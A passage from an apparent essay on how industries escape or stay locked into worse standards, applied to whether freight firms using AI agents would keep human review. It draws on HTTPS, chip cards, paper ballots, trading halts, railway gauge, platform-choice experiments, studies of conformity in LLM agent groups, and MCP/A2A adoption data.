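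Nearly every visitor's browser could already use HTTPS, so once certificates were free and easy to install, a website could protect its visitors without waiting for other sites. A freight company can similarly give its own clerks a better one-page summary without outside help. Longer-lasting offers are more like DNSSEC because the carriers have to take part.

Adopting DNSSEC early could even lose a site some of its visitors. *Measuring the Practical Impact of DNSSEC Deployment* (2013) points out that some resolvers are faulty and incompatible with DNSSEC, so people who rely on them can't reach signed sites. A site owner therefore had to weigh protecting some visitors against losing others. HTTPS also removed part of the reason for adopting DNSSEC, because a browser sent to the wrong machine will usually warn its user that the certificate doesn't match. A freight company with a good automatic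 checker might likewise feel less need for clerks.

Small discounts helped in some countries. The organisations that run Sweden's .se and the Netherlands' .nl domains gave them to companies that sell domain names if the companies signed the names correctly. Large sellers then signed all their customers' names at once, and by 2017 about half of the names under each domain were signed.

Routing has a similar weakness. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which addresses they can reach, and the original protocol doesn't check whether an announcement is true. In February 2008 Pakistan Telecom, trying to block YouTube within Pakistan, announced YouTube's addresses to the rest of the world and cut off many foreign users for about two hours. Engineers had known of the danger for years. Chan, Dash and colleagues (2006) noted in *Modeling Adoptability of Secure BGP Protocols*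 that several secure versions of BGP existed but had made little progress towards adoption.

In 2011, the regional address registries began offering a simpler safeguard. Address holders publish a signed statement of which network may announce their addresses, and other networks can reject announcements that contradict it. These statements took until May 2024 to cover half of the routes in IPv4, the older and larger part of the address system. Large carriers made an important difference when they began rejecting false routes, as AT&T did in 2019, because this also protects customers who have installed nothing.

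This safeguard checks only where a route begins. BGPsec, published in 2017, also signs each step along the way, but hardly any network uses it. A path is fully signed only if every network on it takes part. If a random half of all networks signed, only about 6% of four-network paths would be fully signed (½ to the fourth power), and with 90% taking part, 66% would be. The same problem arises when a shipment passes through the agents of a shipper, a broker, a barge firm and a trucking firm, if a reviewer needs all four companies' records to understand what went wrong.

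### Chip cards and liability

A payment card's magnetic stripe holds the same data at every purchase, so a thief who copies it can make a working counterfeit. A chip produces a new code each time, so a copied code is useless for the next purchase. Britain and much of Europe moved to chips in the 2000s, but American banks and shops mostly stayed with the stripe. Chip cards and chip readers were each of little use until the other was common. Shops also had less reason to buy readers because the bank that issued a card usually bore the loss if someone counterfeited it.

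In 2011 Visa announced a rule change, and the other large card networks adopted similar rules. From 1 October 2015, the loss from a counterfeit card used in an American shop would fall on whichever side had not moved to chips. If a bank had issued a chip card but the shop could only swipe the stripe, the shop's side would pay.

Suppose a reader costs a shop $500 and would prevent $200 a year in counterfeit losses. Under the old rules the shop saved nothing by buying one, because the bank bore those losses. The new rules shift them to the shop, so the reader pays for itself in two and a half years, even if no other shop buys one. The shop's liability without a reader also grows as banks issue more chip cards, because more of the counterfeits it accepts will be copies of chip cards.

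Visa counted 392,000 American merchant locations that accepted chip cards in September 2015 and 3.7 million in June 2019. By Visa's figures, counterfeit losses at merchants that had switched to chip cards fell by 87% between September 2015 and March 2019. Petrol stations lagged because new pumps were expensive, and the card networks postponed the stations' deadline from 2017 to 2021. Most American cards still also carry a magnetic stripe, which Mastercard plans to remove from all its cards by 2033.

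Some of the fraud moved to remote purchases, where nobody presents a card. The Federal Reserve estimated that in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote fraud, mostly online, rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion, so total card fraud increased slightly. A new rule for large freight contracts might likewise shift errors to smaller contracts, or lead companies to split large contracts into small ones.

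The liability shift also didn't strengthen the human check at the till. Shop assistants were supposed to compare the customer's signature with the one on the card, but few did so carefully, and in April 2018 the main American card networks stopped requiring signatures. Liability gives companies a reason to choose the cheapest way to prevent losses, which in this case was a chip. If companies bore more of the losses from their agents' mistakes, they might buy automatic checkers instead of hiring reviewers. If a rule excused any company with a human approval step, the cheapest way to qualify would be to have someone click "approve" without checking carefully.

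### Paper ballots

American voting machines are the closest case to restoring human review, because they lacked a record that people could read. After Florida's disputed presidential count in 2000, Congress passed the Help America Vote Act of 2002 and provided more than $3 billion, much of it for new voting equipment. Many counties bought touchscreen machines that stored votes only in electronic memory. If someone questioned the result, officials could print the stored totals again, but they had no ballots to count by hand.

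In November 2006, about 18,000 electronic ballots in Sarasota County, Florida, recorded no vote in a race for Congress decided by 369 votes. Voters might have skipped the race, overlooked it on a badly designed screen or lost their votes to faulty software. Later government tests found no fault in the machines, but no test could recover what each voter had intended. In 2007, Florida passed a law moving most voters to paper ballots, which counties had in place for the 2008 elections.

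Other states took much longer. Network effects can't explain the delay, because one county's choice of machine barely affects its neighbours and a county could go back to paper on its own. Counties had recently spent their federal money on machines that they expected to use for ten years or more, and some officials trusted the machines and disliked handling paper. Even without lock-in in the sense used here, human review can therefore be absent for a long time simply because those in charge don't want it enough to pay for it.

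Mandates and funding eventually restored paper voting records almost everywhere. Virginia withdrew approval for its remaining paperless machines in September 2017, two months before an election. Congress provided $380 million for election security in 2018 and another $425 million in late 2019. A federal judge barred Georgia from using its paperless machines after 2019. According to the federal cybersecurity agency, the share of votes with a paper record rose from about 82% in 2016 to about 95% in 2020. Louisiana still used paperless machines statewide for in-person voting in 2024, twenty-two years after the Act that paid for many such machines.

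Georgia's paper ballots proved useful in November 2020, when officials counted about five million presidential votes by hand and confirmed who had won. Checking an election usually takes much less work. In 2017, Colorado introduced a statewide risk-limiting audit, in which officials compare a random sample of paper ballots with the machines' records of the same ballots. Limiting the chance of missing a wrong result to 5% takes an error-free sample of about 60 ballots if the winner leads by ten percentage points, and about 600 if the lead is one point. A freight company could sample its agent's bookings in a similar way, but this would count as human review only if the company could still cancel bad bookings.

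Providing a readable record doesn't ensure that anyone reads it. Many jurisdictions, including Georgia, now use touchscreens that print the voter's choices on paper. In a mock election described by University of Michigan researchers in 2020, the machines changed one vote on every printed ballot. Without prompting, about 40% of participants looked over their printout, and fewer than 7% told a poll worker that something was wrong. Forty percent is low for a check that takes a few seconds and concerns the voter's own choices, and a clerk approving an agent's fortieth contract of the day has more to read and less personal interest in it.

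### Trading halts

Share trading is the clearest case of a safeguard that came back in another form. People on exchange floors once handled most American trades, but by 2010 computers matched nearly all orders within fractions of a second. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main share indexes fell by several per cent in a few minutes and soon recovered most of the loss. The two federal market regulators found in their joint report that September that more than 20,000 trades had taken place at prices at least 60% away from the shares' values moments earlier. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000.

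The New York Stock Exchange already had a rule that briefly slowed trading in a share whose price moved too fast, which gave people on its floor time to step in. Orders could go instead to other exchanges, which kept trading at full speed. A freight company that pauses when its rivals don't loses loads to them in much the same way.

By contrast, an automatic pause helped in the market for share-index futures, which are contracts on the future level of an index. The Chicago exchange's system stopped trading in the most important contract for five seconds, and prices steadied soon after it resumed. Five seconds was too short for anyone to review individual orders, but it was long enough for other traders' programs, and some of the people watching them, to place new ones.

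The Securities and Exchange Commission approved the first halts for individual shares on 10 June 2010, five weeks after the crash. The halts applied on every exchange, so traders could no longer avoid them by sending orders to a faster one. From 2013 a more refined system replaced them, setting a band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes. If a large company's share has averaged $40 and the band is 5%, as it is for most of the day, nobody can trade the share below $38 or above $42. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, all exchanges stop trading the share for at least five minutes.

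Human approval of each trade did not return. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each trade could handle 2,880 in an eight-hour day, so a market with ten million trades a day would need about 3,500 reviewers. Every price would also be out of date by the time somebody approved it. People instead set the limits in advance and use the halts to find out whether news explains a sudden move. They could also review some trades afterwards. Exchange officials were able to cancel the 20,000 extreme trades of 6 May partly because shares and money took three days to change hands.

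The automatic controls have also failed at times. In November 2010 the Commission required brokers to run automatic checks on orders before sending them to an exchange. Yet in August 2012 faulty software at the broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. The Commission later found that Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails pointing to the error before trading opened, and that nobody had acted on them. On 24 August 2015, the exchanges' own rules triggered 1,278 halts in 471 shares and funds. Many were in funds that hold other shares, and the halts made some of those funds harder to price.

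For freight agents, the equivalent would be a rule requiring every platform to pause bookings on a route when its prices leave a normal range. This could stop a sudden run of absurd bookings, but it would miss chilled food booked on an unrefrigerated truck at a normal price. Only a check of the individual booking would catch that.

### Converting the Southern railways in two days

The history of railway gauge shows how competitors can change a standard together, although gauge concerns compatibility rather than safety. *The Standardization of Track Gauge on North American Railways, 1830–1890* (Puffert, 2000) counts nine regions with different common gauges in North America by the 1860s. By the early 1880s, only the South still had a large network on a different gauge, with rails 5 feet apart. *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility* (Gross, 2019) describes how the Southern railways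 changed 13,000 miles of track in 36 hours.

Goods could already cross between gauges, because a steam hoist at each crossing point lifted the cars so that workers could swap the wheel assemblies underneath. This required yards full of spare wheels, and the mismatched cars ran slowly, damaged track and could tip over on curves. Even so, a railway gained little by converting alone. A railway at the edge of the region would only move the change of gauge from one end of its line to the other, and one in the interior would cut itself off from its neighbours.

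Two railways linking the South to the Midwest converted in 1881 and 1885, which put pressure on their competitors and showed how to do the work. In July 1885 the members of a Southern railway and steamship association agreed in principle to follow, and in February 1886 they fixed the dates. Workers spent weeks preparing the track and some of the cars. Traffic stopped on the evening of 30 May, crews moved one rail three inches inwards, and trains were running again by the end of 1 June. The railways chose a gauge of 4 feet 9 inches, half an inch wider than the standard but compatible with it. Between 1885 and 1887, the share of Southern track that could take standard trains rose from 29% to 92%.

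Gross estimates that the conversion cost at least $1.2 million, or about $31 million in 2019 money. One railway spent roughly 1.6 times the annual direct cost of its breaks in gauge, so it could recover the expense in under two years if those costs disappeared. Afterwards no railway had a reason to return to the old gauge, since doing so would have cut it off again. In the terms of the earlier models, this was a coordination problem that a joint move was enough to solve.

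The association was also a price cartel that had fixed rates since 1875, audited its members' accounts and refused through traffic to railways that stayed outside. The cartel gave the railways a place to plan the conversion and let them keep the savings. On the shorter routes that Gross studied, railways' share of freight rose from 40% to 56% at the expense of steamships, but prices didn't fall. Total shipments on those routes grew no faster than on longer ones, where the conversion made less difference. Gross suggests that without either collusion or mergers, the conversion might not have happened at that time or on that scale.

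Other countries have taken far longer to convert their railway gauges. Puffert notes that Spain kept its own gauge because changing it would cost an estimated $5 billion, and that India and Australia have made substantial progress only recently, after more than a century. Puffert also describes how divided ownership delayed the replacement of Britain's small coal wagons. Larger wagons would have cut railway operating costs by about 56%, but collieries owned many of the old ones, and the law required railways to either carry them or compensate their owners. The railways would also have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone. The wagons were replaced only after the government nationalised the coal and railway industries in the 1940s.

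### Which levers exist for AI agents

The cases differ in what got people to move and in whether a person gained a chance to check anything.

| Main lever | Case | Speed and extent | Part left to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper | HTTPS | From 30–45% to 95–99% of Chrome page loads in about five years | A prompt for rare unencrypted public sites, from 2026 |
| Gatekeeper (large carriers) | BGP route validation | Half of IPv4 routes covered after thirteen years | Network staff set the rules and investigate failures |
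| Weak or local incentives | DNSSEC | About 1% of .com names seven years after operators signed the root, but about half in Sweden and the Netherlands | Domain owners decide whether to sign |
| Liability | Chip cards | From 392,000 to 3.7 million US merchant locations in under four years | Signature checks largely disappeared |
| Mandate and funding | Paper ballots | From about 82% of votes in 2016 to about 95% in 2020 | Voters and officials can check the paper |
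| Mandate | Trading halts | First halts after five weeks, fuller system after three years | People set limits and can respond during a pause |
| Joint conversion | Southern railway gauge | From 29% to 92% of track within two years, with two days of main work | None, since the change concerned compatibility |

AI agents already have gatekeepers, such as freight platforms, which can decide how long offers stay open, and makers of agent software, which can decide whether an approval step is on by default. A platform with many carriers could require every offer above 20,000 euros to stay open for an hour, so pausing for human review would no longer be a disadvantage on that platform. But a platform that earns a fee on each booking may lose money when bookings slow down, whereas Google risked little revenue by warning people about HTTP. Carriers could also take their loads to a faster platform,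 as orders went to faster exchanges on 6 May 2010.

Companies can change liability by contract without waiting for a new law. A freight platform's terms could make a carrier bear part of the loss from an obviously mistaken booking if the carrier's offer gave the buyer no time to check. If holding an offer open for an hour costs the carrier 3 euros, and the new term adds 5 euros to its expected losses on each offer that expires at once, the carrier would hold the offer open. Card networks could impose such a change because banks and shops both needed them, but few freight platforms have that much power. It may also be harder to prove that a check would have caught the mistake than to prove that a shop had no chip reader.

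Governments can mandate human review, and some AI laws already do so for certain uses. The ballot case suggests that funding matters too, but ballot printers and scanners are occasional purchases, whereas reviewers need salaries every year. A grant for new software could leave a company with pause points and readable records but nobody able to judge them. The trading case shows that a regulator can act within weeks when the safeguard is automatic and a few exchanges control the market, but freight involves many more companies and borders.

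Trade associations and standards bodies could organise a joint conversion. They would have to keep talks about review separate from talks about prices, since cartels like the one that organised the American railway conversion have been illegal in the United States since 1890. Agreeing on a date would be enough if the firms faced a coordination problem, but in a prisoner's dilemma the association would also need inspections and penalties. The firms could change their agents' settings overnight, but they would have to start hiring and training clerks months earlier.

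## Laboratory experiments on getting stuck with a worse standard

In these experiments, players choose between "platforms", which stand for any product that is more useful when other people use it too. Researchers can make one platform worse by design, give it a head start and repeat the contest with new players. Historians cannot test what would have happened if a different keyboard had led in the 1880s, and they still disagree about which keyboard is better.

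### Sixty markets that found the better platform

*The Quest for QWERTY* (Hossain and Morgan, 2009) tested whether a head start can make a worse product win simply because people expect one another to use it. According to HKUST (2010), Hossain's university in Hong Kong, 80 people took part in markets of four, each with two players of each type, such as two buyers and two sellers. For the first five of 15 periods, only one platform was open, usually the worse one. In each of the remaining ten, players chose between two platforms.

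Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, later repeated the experiment and list its payoffs. In one version, platform A costs 2 points a period and platform B costs 5. After paying this fee, a buyer earns the following number of points (a seller's payoffs mirror these):

| Who else is on the buyer's platform | A (better) | B (worse) | B after Heggedal and Helland's change |
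|---|---|---|---|
| No seller | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One seller | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| One seller and the other buyer | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Both sellers | 10 | 8 | 19 |
| Both sellers and the other buyer | 9 | 7 | 7 |

Each player earns 9 if all four use A and 7 if all four use B. A player who switches alone earns only 1, so both outcomes are equilibria. In theory, a market that starts on B could stay there.

Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009) quotes Hossain and Morgan's finding that none of their sixty laboratory markets got stuck on the worse platform. When the better platform arrived second and charged the higher fee, it grew more slowly but still had 90% of the market after four periods. When the worse platform arrived second, it attracted some players for two periods and then lost them. According to HKUST, Hossain and Morgan concluded that getting stuck is a bigger problem in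 economic theory than in real markets.

Escape is easy in small groups, however. If one buyer and one seller leave B together, each earns 7 on A, the same as before, so two people can try the better platform without losing anything. In the ten-firm freight market, five firms would have to add review together to avoid a loss.

The economist Tom Bozzo (2009) objected that the experiment leaves out increasing returns as Arthur and David understood them. Bozzo's main complaint is that a platform's payoff depends on who is using it now, not on how many people have used it before. After five periods as the only platform, B is worth the same as at the start. If each of the twenty uses in those periods had improved B by 0.1 points, a market on B would have had a payoff of 9 by the time A opened, the same as a market on A. Bozzo also points out that all the players are there from the beginning, so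 the order of arrival cannot matter. But Bozzo wrongly accepts that the game has only one equilibrium. The experiment does test whether a head start can trap people through their expectations, and in these markets the head start did not trap them.

### One changed payoff

Heggedal and Helland ran the game with 108 students in Norway, using Hossain and Morgan's software and instructions. They kept the original payoffs for 48 of the students, and most of those markets again settled on the better platform. For the other 60, they raised one payoff on the worse platform, B, as shown in the last column of the table. The only buyer on B with both sellers there now earned 19 instead of 8.

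The change shouldn't matter to players who reason as standard theory assumes. A buyer in that position already earned more by using B (8 points) than by leaving (1 point). The position also can't last, because the absent buyer is earning 1 point and would earn 7 by coming back. When everyone uses B, each player still earns 7 points, compared with 9 on A.

Yet coordination collapsed. Each session consisted of three 15-period markets, with the groups reshuffled in between. Averaging Heggedal and Helland's figures for the last ten periods of the final markets gives these shares of choices for the better platform:

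| Platform with the head start | Original payoffs | One payoff raised |
|---|---|---|
| Worse, with the higher fee | 93% | 24% |
| Worse, with the lower fee | 98% | 33% |
| Better, with the lower fee | 99% | 51% |

Each figure comes from only four or five markets, but the gap between the columns is far too large to be chance. Heggedal and Helland found that the players' behaviour fits a simple form of learning, in which people return to whatever has paid them well. A player who has earned 19 on B once is likely to choose B again, even though the other players are doing the same and the 19 rarely recurs.

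The head start mattered too, contrary to Hossain and Morgan's result. Heggedal and Helland estimate that starting with the worse platform lowered the chance of choosing the better one by about 11 percentage points with the raised payoff and 9 with the original payoffs, though the second estimate is less certain. An early monopoly by the worse platform can therefore reduce the better one's chances without deciding which wins.

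These failures were not lock-in, because the markets almost never settled on the worse platform. With the raised payoff, 27% of players changed platform from one period to the next in the final markets, compared with 4% under the original payoffs. Freight firms might behave similarly if an agent without review occasionally made a very large profit while its rivals were waiting for approval. The memory of that profit could keep drawing firms away from review, but they would keep switching, so a regulator or trade association could still shift the market toward review.

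In *Competing Matchmakers*, Hossain, Minor and Morgan (2011) found that markets moved to the more efficient platform when the two differed mainly in quality, even where both could have survived. Heggedal and Helland note one exception in that work, in which the better platform got only 50–60% of the market when the worse one was the safer choice for someone unsure what the others would do. Safety cannot explain all the coordination failures in Heggedal and Helland's own experiment, because coordination also broke down in the version where the better platform was the safer choice.

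### Reluctance to go first

Heggedal, Helland and Joslin (2016), in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, tested Farrell and Saloner's theory about firms that don't know one another's preferences. Two players start on an old platform, and each privately receives a random number from 0 to 10 that determines how much the new one is worth to them. In the first stage, each can either move permanently or wait. In the second stage, anyone who waited sees what the other did and chooses again.

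If both players stay, each gets 7. If both move, each gets their own number plus 2. If only one moves, the player who stays gets 5, and the player who moves gets their own number in the safer version of the game or half of it in the riskier one. A player with an 8 would therefore get 10 if both moved. Moving alone, they would get 8 in the safer version and 4 in the riskier one.

In theory, players with numbers below 3 never move, those between 3 and a cut-off wait for their partner to move first, and those above the cut-off move first. The cut-off is 6 in the safer version and 7.3 in the riskier one. A player with an 8 should move first even in the riskier version. The partner will follow unless their number is below 3, so moving first is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2 on average. Waiting is worth only about 7.8, because few partners will move first.

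Over 1,913 games, players mostly behaved as the theory predicts, but they were more hesitant to lead than it predicts. Among players with high numbers, 92% moved first in the safer version and 71% in the riskier one. Players in the middle range were much less hesitant to follow. They followed a leader about 90% of the time, and when nobody led, more than 90% of them stayed put.

A freight firm that adds review alone faces something like the riskier version, since it falls from 9 to 5 in the ten-firm example. The experiment suggests that too few firms would go first but that others would readily follow. However, leading is easier in the experiment than it would be in freight, because one follower is enough and nobody can undo a move. A freight firm can switch its approval step off again next week, so its partners have less reason to expect the step to last.

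Heggedal and colleagues also let 20 people send a non-binding message before the first stage. Among pairs with the same preference, earnings rose from 89% to 95% of the maximum. Unlike freight firms that hope to win loads from slower rivals, the players had no reason to mislead each other, since a player who stayed while the partner moved got 5 instead of 7.

Subsidies looked less promising in calculations by Heggedal and colleagues, who did not test them on players. Whether a planner rewarded joint moves or compensated leaders whom nobody followed, each point of subsidy would raise the players' payoffs by less than one point.

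### When a group abandons a harmful norm

Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, designed a game in which a norm benefits everyone at first and later harms them, as a norm of leaving out human review might in freight. They divided 1,020 people into 54 groups, most with 20 members. In each period the members met in random pairs and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue. Then, one by one, players began to earn more from green, until blue was worse for everyone.

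Two players who chose different colours both paid a penalty, which was larger for a player whose colour was less common. The first people to choose green therefore paid the most. Let b be what a player gains by choosing the colour they prefer, p the largest possible penalty and q the share of the group that has moved to green. If the penalty grows in proportion to the number choosing the other colour, a player expects to lose p(1 − q)² by choosing green and pq² by choosing blue. The difference is p(1 − 2q), so green becomes the better choice once

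q = 0.5 − 0.5·b/p.

With a maximum penalty of 100, this tipping threshold is 43% of the group when the gain is 14 and 30% when the gain is 40.

Some players will move before that point because they expect their example to hasten the change. Taking this into account, Andreoni and colleagues predicted that groups would abandon blue if the threshold was below about 35% and stay trapped if it was higher. The prediction held for 96% of the groups. Those who started a change tended to tolerate risk better and dislike conformity more than the others.

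The break-even points in the two versions of the ten-firm freight market fall on either side of that line. When a mismatch hurts both partners equally, a firm breaks even on review once two of the other nine firms (22%) have it. When carriers can sell the space to someone else, it breaks even once four of the nine (44%) do. The exact line would surely differ in a real industry, but the comparison shows how much the break-even point depends on what happens to the firms that don't wait for review.

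In one condition, the players themselves chose the penalty for a mismatch, and they set it so high that the harmful norm persisted. Freight companies also set penalties for one another when they decide how long an offer stays open. If they judge this as badly as the players did, the market could stay without human review even though its members could lower the penalty for review by keeping offers open longer.

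### What the players did not have to risk

Students in Heggedal and Helland's experiment earned about 200 kroner for 75 minutes, and those in the test of Farrell and Saloner's theory earned about 250 kroner, or 36 dollars. Nobody could go bankrupt or lose their job by moving first. Nobody had to retrain staff or replace equipment either, and that may matter more than the small stakes.

Suppose that all four players in Hossain and Morgan's game are on B with ten periods left. A player who moves to A alone loses 12 points over the two periods before the others follow, then gains 2 points in each of the remaining eight, for a net gain of 4. With a switching cost of 10 points, that player would instead lose 6 overall, but all four would still gain 10 each if they moved together at once. A modest switching cost can therefore make a joint move necessary in a market that one patient player could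 otherwise have shifted to the better standard.

The players could also read in a table that A paid more. In freight, by contrast, if one unreviewed booking in 200 goes wrong, about 95% of firms would see no bad booking in their first ten. The sixty successful markets are therefore good evidence about designs whose faults everyone can see and which people can leave for free. A company that can switch on an approval step in its settings can do so almost for free, but the benefits are harder to see. The experiments are much weaker evidence about a company that has already let its rate clerks go.

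### Conventions among language models

In freight, the agents may do some of the choosing. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied whether groups of language models form conventions. They repeatedly drew two agents from a group of 24 and had each pick a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw only its own last five rounds and wasn't told that it belonged to a group. Every group still settled on one letter, usually within about 15 rounds.

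Flint Ashery and colleagues then started groups in full agreement and added committed agents, which always chose a different letter. The minority needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with. In experiments with people, the figure was about 25%. One model's groups dropped the less favoured letter even without any committed agents.

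The letters were equally good, so these groups weren't stuck with a worse standard. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the differences between them are a reason not to apply any single threshold to current agents. Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg argued that the models may have recognised a well-known game from their training data. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that the models they questioned described themselves as playing against one opponent, and that a memorised rule to repeat whatever worked would not let a minority overturn a convention. That answers the claim that the outcome was memorised, but training could still influence which conventions the models favour.

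Chance matters less in larger groups. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) recorded the choice probabilities of four models and used them to simulate much larger groups. In small groups, early accidents could decide which of two words won. Beyond a certain size, which ranged from two agents to about 10,000, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. Large populations of identical agents may therefore resemble Page's brown balls, which win every time the process is rerun, more than Arthur's random walk.

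The closest parallel to lock-in comes from De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*. They showed each agent the opinions of all the others and asked which of two opinions it supported, using nine models and a hundred pairs of opinions. The probability of choosing the first opinion closely followed

P = ½·{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1},

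where m runs from −1 (everyone holds the second opinion) to 1 (everyone holds the first), β measures conformity and h measures the model's own leaning. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1.

With β = 2 and a leaning of h = 0.1 toward the first opinion, an agent in an evenly divided group chooses that opinion 60% of the time. If about 96% of the group holds the second opinion, the agent chooses the first only about 4% of the time, so the group keeps the second opinion despite its members' leaning. With a stronger leaning of h = 0.5, an agent facing the same majority would choose the first opinion about 15% of the time. If all the agents updated together, the share holding the first opinion would rise to about 15%, then 31%, then 62%, and the group would no longer be stuck with the second.

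De Marzo and colleagues also temporarily added agents that never changed their answer to groups of 50. On a question about sex and gender, 35 of these agents moved the group to the opposite opinion, and it stayed there after they left. On renewable energy, even 225 had no lasting effect. Groups of Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, could get stuck on more than 60% of the opinion pairs, and groups of ChatGPT agents could get stuck on about 30%. The agents had no money at stake and no memory of earlier rounds, so conformity alone kept the groups stuck.

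A committed minority's position in the network also matters. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026), 10,000 simulated agents interacted only with their neighbours in a network. In the most uneven network, it typically took a committed minority of 3% to overturn a convention if its members were the best-connected agents, 16% if they were placed at random and 35% if they were the least connected. Busy freight platforms are well connected in this sense. If their agents always waited for a reply, other agents might learn to wait too. Far fewer platforms than small carriers might be needed to cause this change.

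Committed agents in these simulations lose nothing by holding out, whereas a platform that waits may lose bookings. Companies can also rewrite their agents' instructions, which the simulated groups could not do, so a habit of not waiting would last only while the companies found it profitable or failed to notice it.

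## Usage data: do AI agents gain from adoption, and can users switch?

Agents without human review can lock in a market only if each company that adopts them makes them more worthwhile for the next. Companies now use agents widely enough for usage records to provide some evidence on this, including the number of software downloads, the number of calls agents make to tools, and the amount of text language models process.

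### The spread of MCP and A2A

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, in November 2024. Developers usually start from a software development kit, a package of ready-made code for one programming language. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports more than 700 million downloads of these kits in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from more than 90 million in November 2025. *MCP Is Now Enterprise Infrastructure* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) puts the monthly figure at about 110 million in April 2026, so nearly all of the increase came in the following seven months.

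These download figures overstate how many people use MCP. OpenAI's kit for building agents and the popular LangChain both include it, so anyone who installs either one also downloads MCP, even if they don't need it. Automated testing can inflate the count further. If a company tests its software on a fresh virtual machine 50 times a day, and each machine downloads the kit, that adds 1,500 downloads in 30 days.

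Downloads also miss some real use. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) tracked downloads of MCP servers, the small programs through which agents reach tools. People who switch on a ready-made connector in the Claude app and companies whose agents call a server on another firm's computers don't download anything. Stein warns that the figures may mostly show which tools developers are trying out. Uber, by contrast, told the April conference that its staff had more than 1,500 agents active each month and ran them over 60,000 times a week. These agents reach Uber's internal services through its own gateway, so public download counts probably miss much of their activity.

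The number of servers is also hard to interpret. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) counted 16,548 servers in the official registry on 14 July 2026 and 24,135 on 22 August. AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs*, a commercial tracker, listed 78,140 on 5 December. Many of these entries may not work. Afsar tried to start 400 randomly chosen servers of a type that runs on the user's own machine. Of these, 48.8% started properly, 37.5% failed, and most of the rest needed a password or key. Afsar tried each server once, so some of the failures may have been temporary.

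AgentMarketIndex found download counts for 24,806 of its listings. Together they had 99 million downloads in 30 days, and ten listings accounted for 65% of those downloads. Two of the ten, "color-space" and "e2e", are general-purpose packages that other software installs for reasons unrelated to MCP. Two Amazon listings further down have the same count, 1,289,880, presumably because they name the same package.

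Counts of tool calls are closer to actual use. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that by August 2026, ChatGPT users' MCP calls had reached 98 times their January level. It doesn't give the January number, so the absolute increase is unknown. One request can also produce several calls, for example to a calendar, an inbox and a document store. *Neon's Agents Pick MCP Over the CLI* (2026) reports that calls at Neon, a database company, have grown by about 14% a week since August, a rate that doubles them roughly every five weeks.

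There is much less data on Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects agents to one another. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* (2026) reports that the number of supporting organisations rose from more than 50 to more than 150 in the protocol's first year. It also reports 22,000 GitHub stars, which are a kind of bookmark. Neither figure measures messages or completed deals, and an organisation can support a protocol without sending a message over it. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) names some users, including Huawei, which uses A2A between its phone assistant and the agents inside apps. It also lists supply chains as one area where A2A is in use, but gives no figures.

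MCP and A2A now both belong to the Agentic AI Foundation. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* announced that Anthropic was giving MCP to this fund, which it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. Google had given A2A to the Linux Foundation, the fund's parent, and A2A moved into the fund in August 2026. IBM had already merged its rival protocol into A2A. The Agentic AI Foundation had 170 members by April 2026 and announced 43 more in May.

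Shared ownership makes it harder for one supplier to lock in its customers. It also gives the foundation some of the influence that browser makers had over web encryption, since one change to a protocol can reach many companies. Browser makers could warn users directly, though, while a foundation depends on its members to build its standards into their products.

### How adoption could make agents more useful

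MCP, a shared protocol, saves developers work. Connecting 20 AI applications to 300 tools separately would take 6,000 connections, but with MCP it would take only 320 implementations, one for each application and tool. The maker of a 21st application would have to build one connection instead of 300. David Soria Parra, who co-created MCP, told the April conference that people adopted it because writing the same connections over and over was miserable.

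Additional tools are a plausible source of increasing returns, and the growth figures are consistent with this. By Stein's count, the number of public tools rose from about 4,900 in January 2025 to 177,000 in February 2026, while monthly server downloads rose from about 80,000 to 14 million. Downloads per tool therefore increased roughly fivefold. But language models also improved greatly over those thirteen months, and better models would have increased downloads even if the extra tools added nothing.

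A better test would use companies whose trading partners adopted agents for an unrelated reason, such as a change of software supplier. If those companies then earned more from their own agents, their partners' adoption would be the likely cause. None of the published growth figures comes from a comparison like this.

The concentration of downloads suggests that the gain from extra tools may be levelling off. In Arthur's model, a market can stay divided if each design stops improving early enough. If ten listings attract most of the downloads and half the servers in a random sample don't start, the next thousand servers probably add little for a typical company. For a freight company, though, one carrier's rate tool could be worth more than all the others combined. Total use is growing quickly, but this doesn't show that each user gains more.

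Shared know-how is another possible source of increasing returns. Soria Parra and Delimarsky count more than 2,500 contributors to MCP, and the April conference drew 1,200 people, twice as many as the previous one. These numbers measure participation, not whether a company now needs less time or money to build a good agent. AI may also be making human know-how less important. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new MCP servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026.

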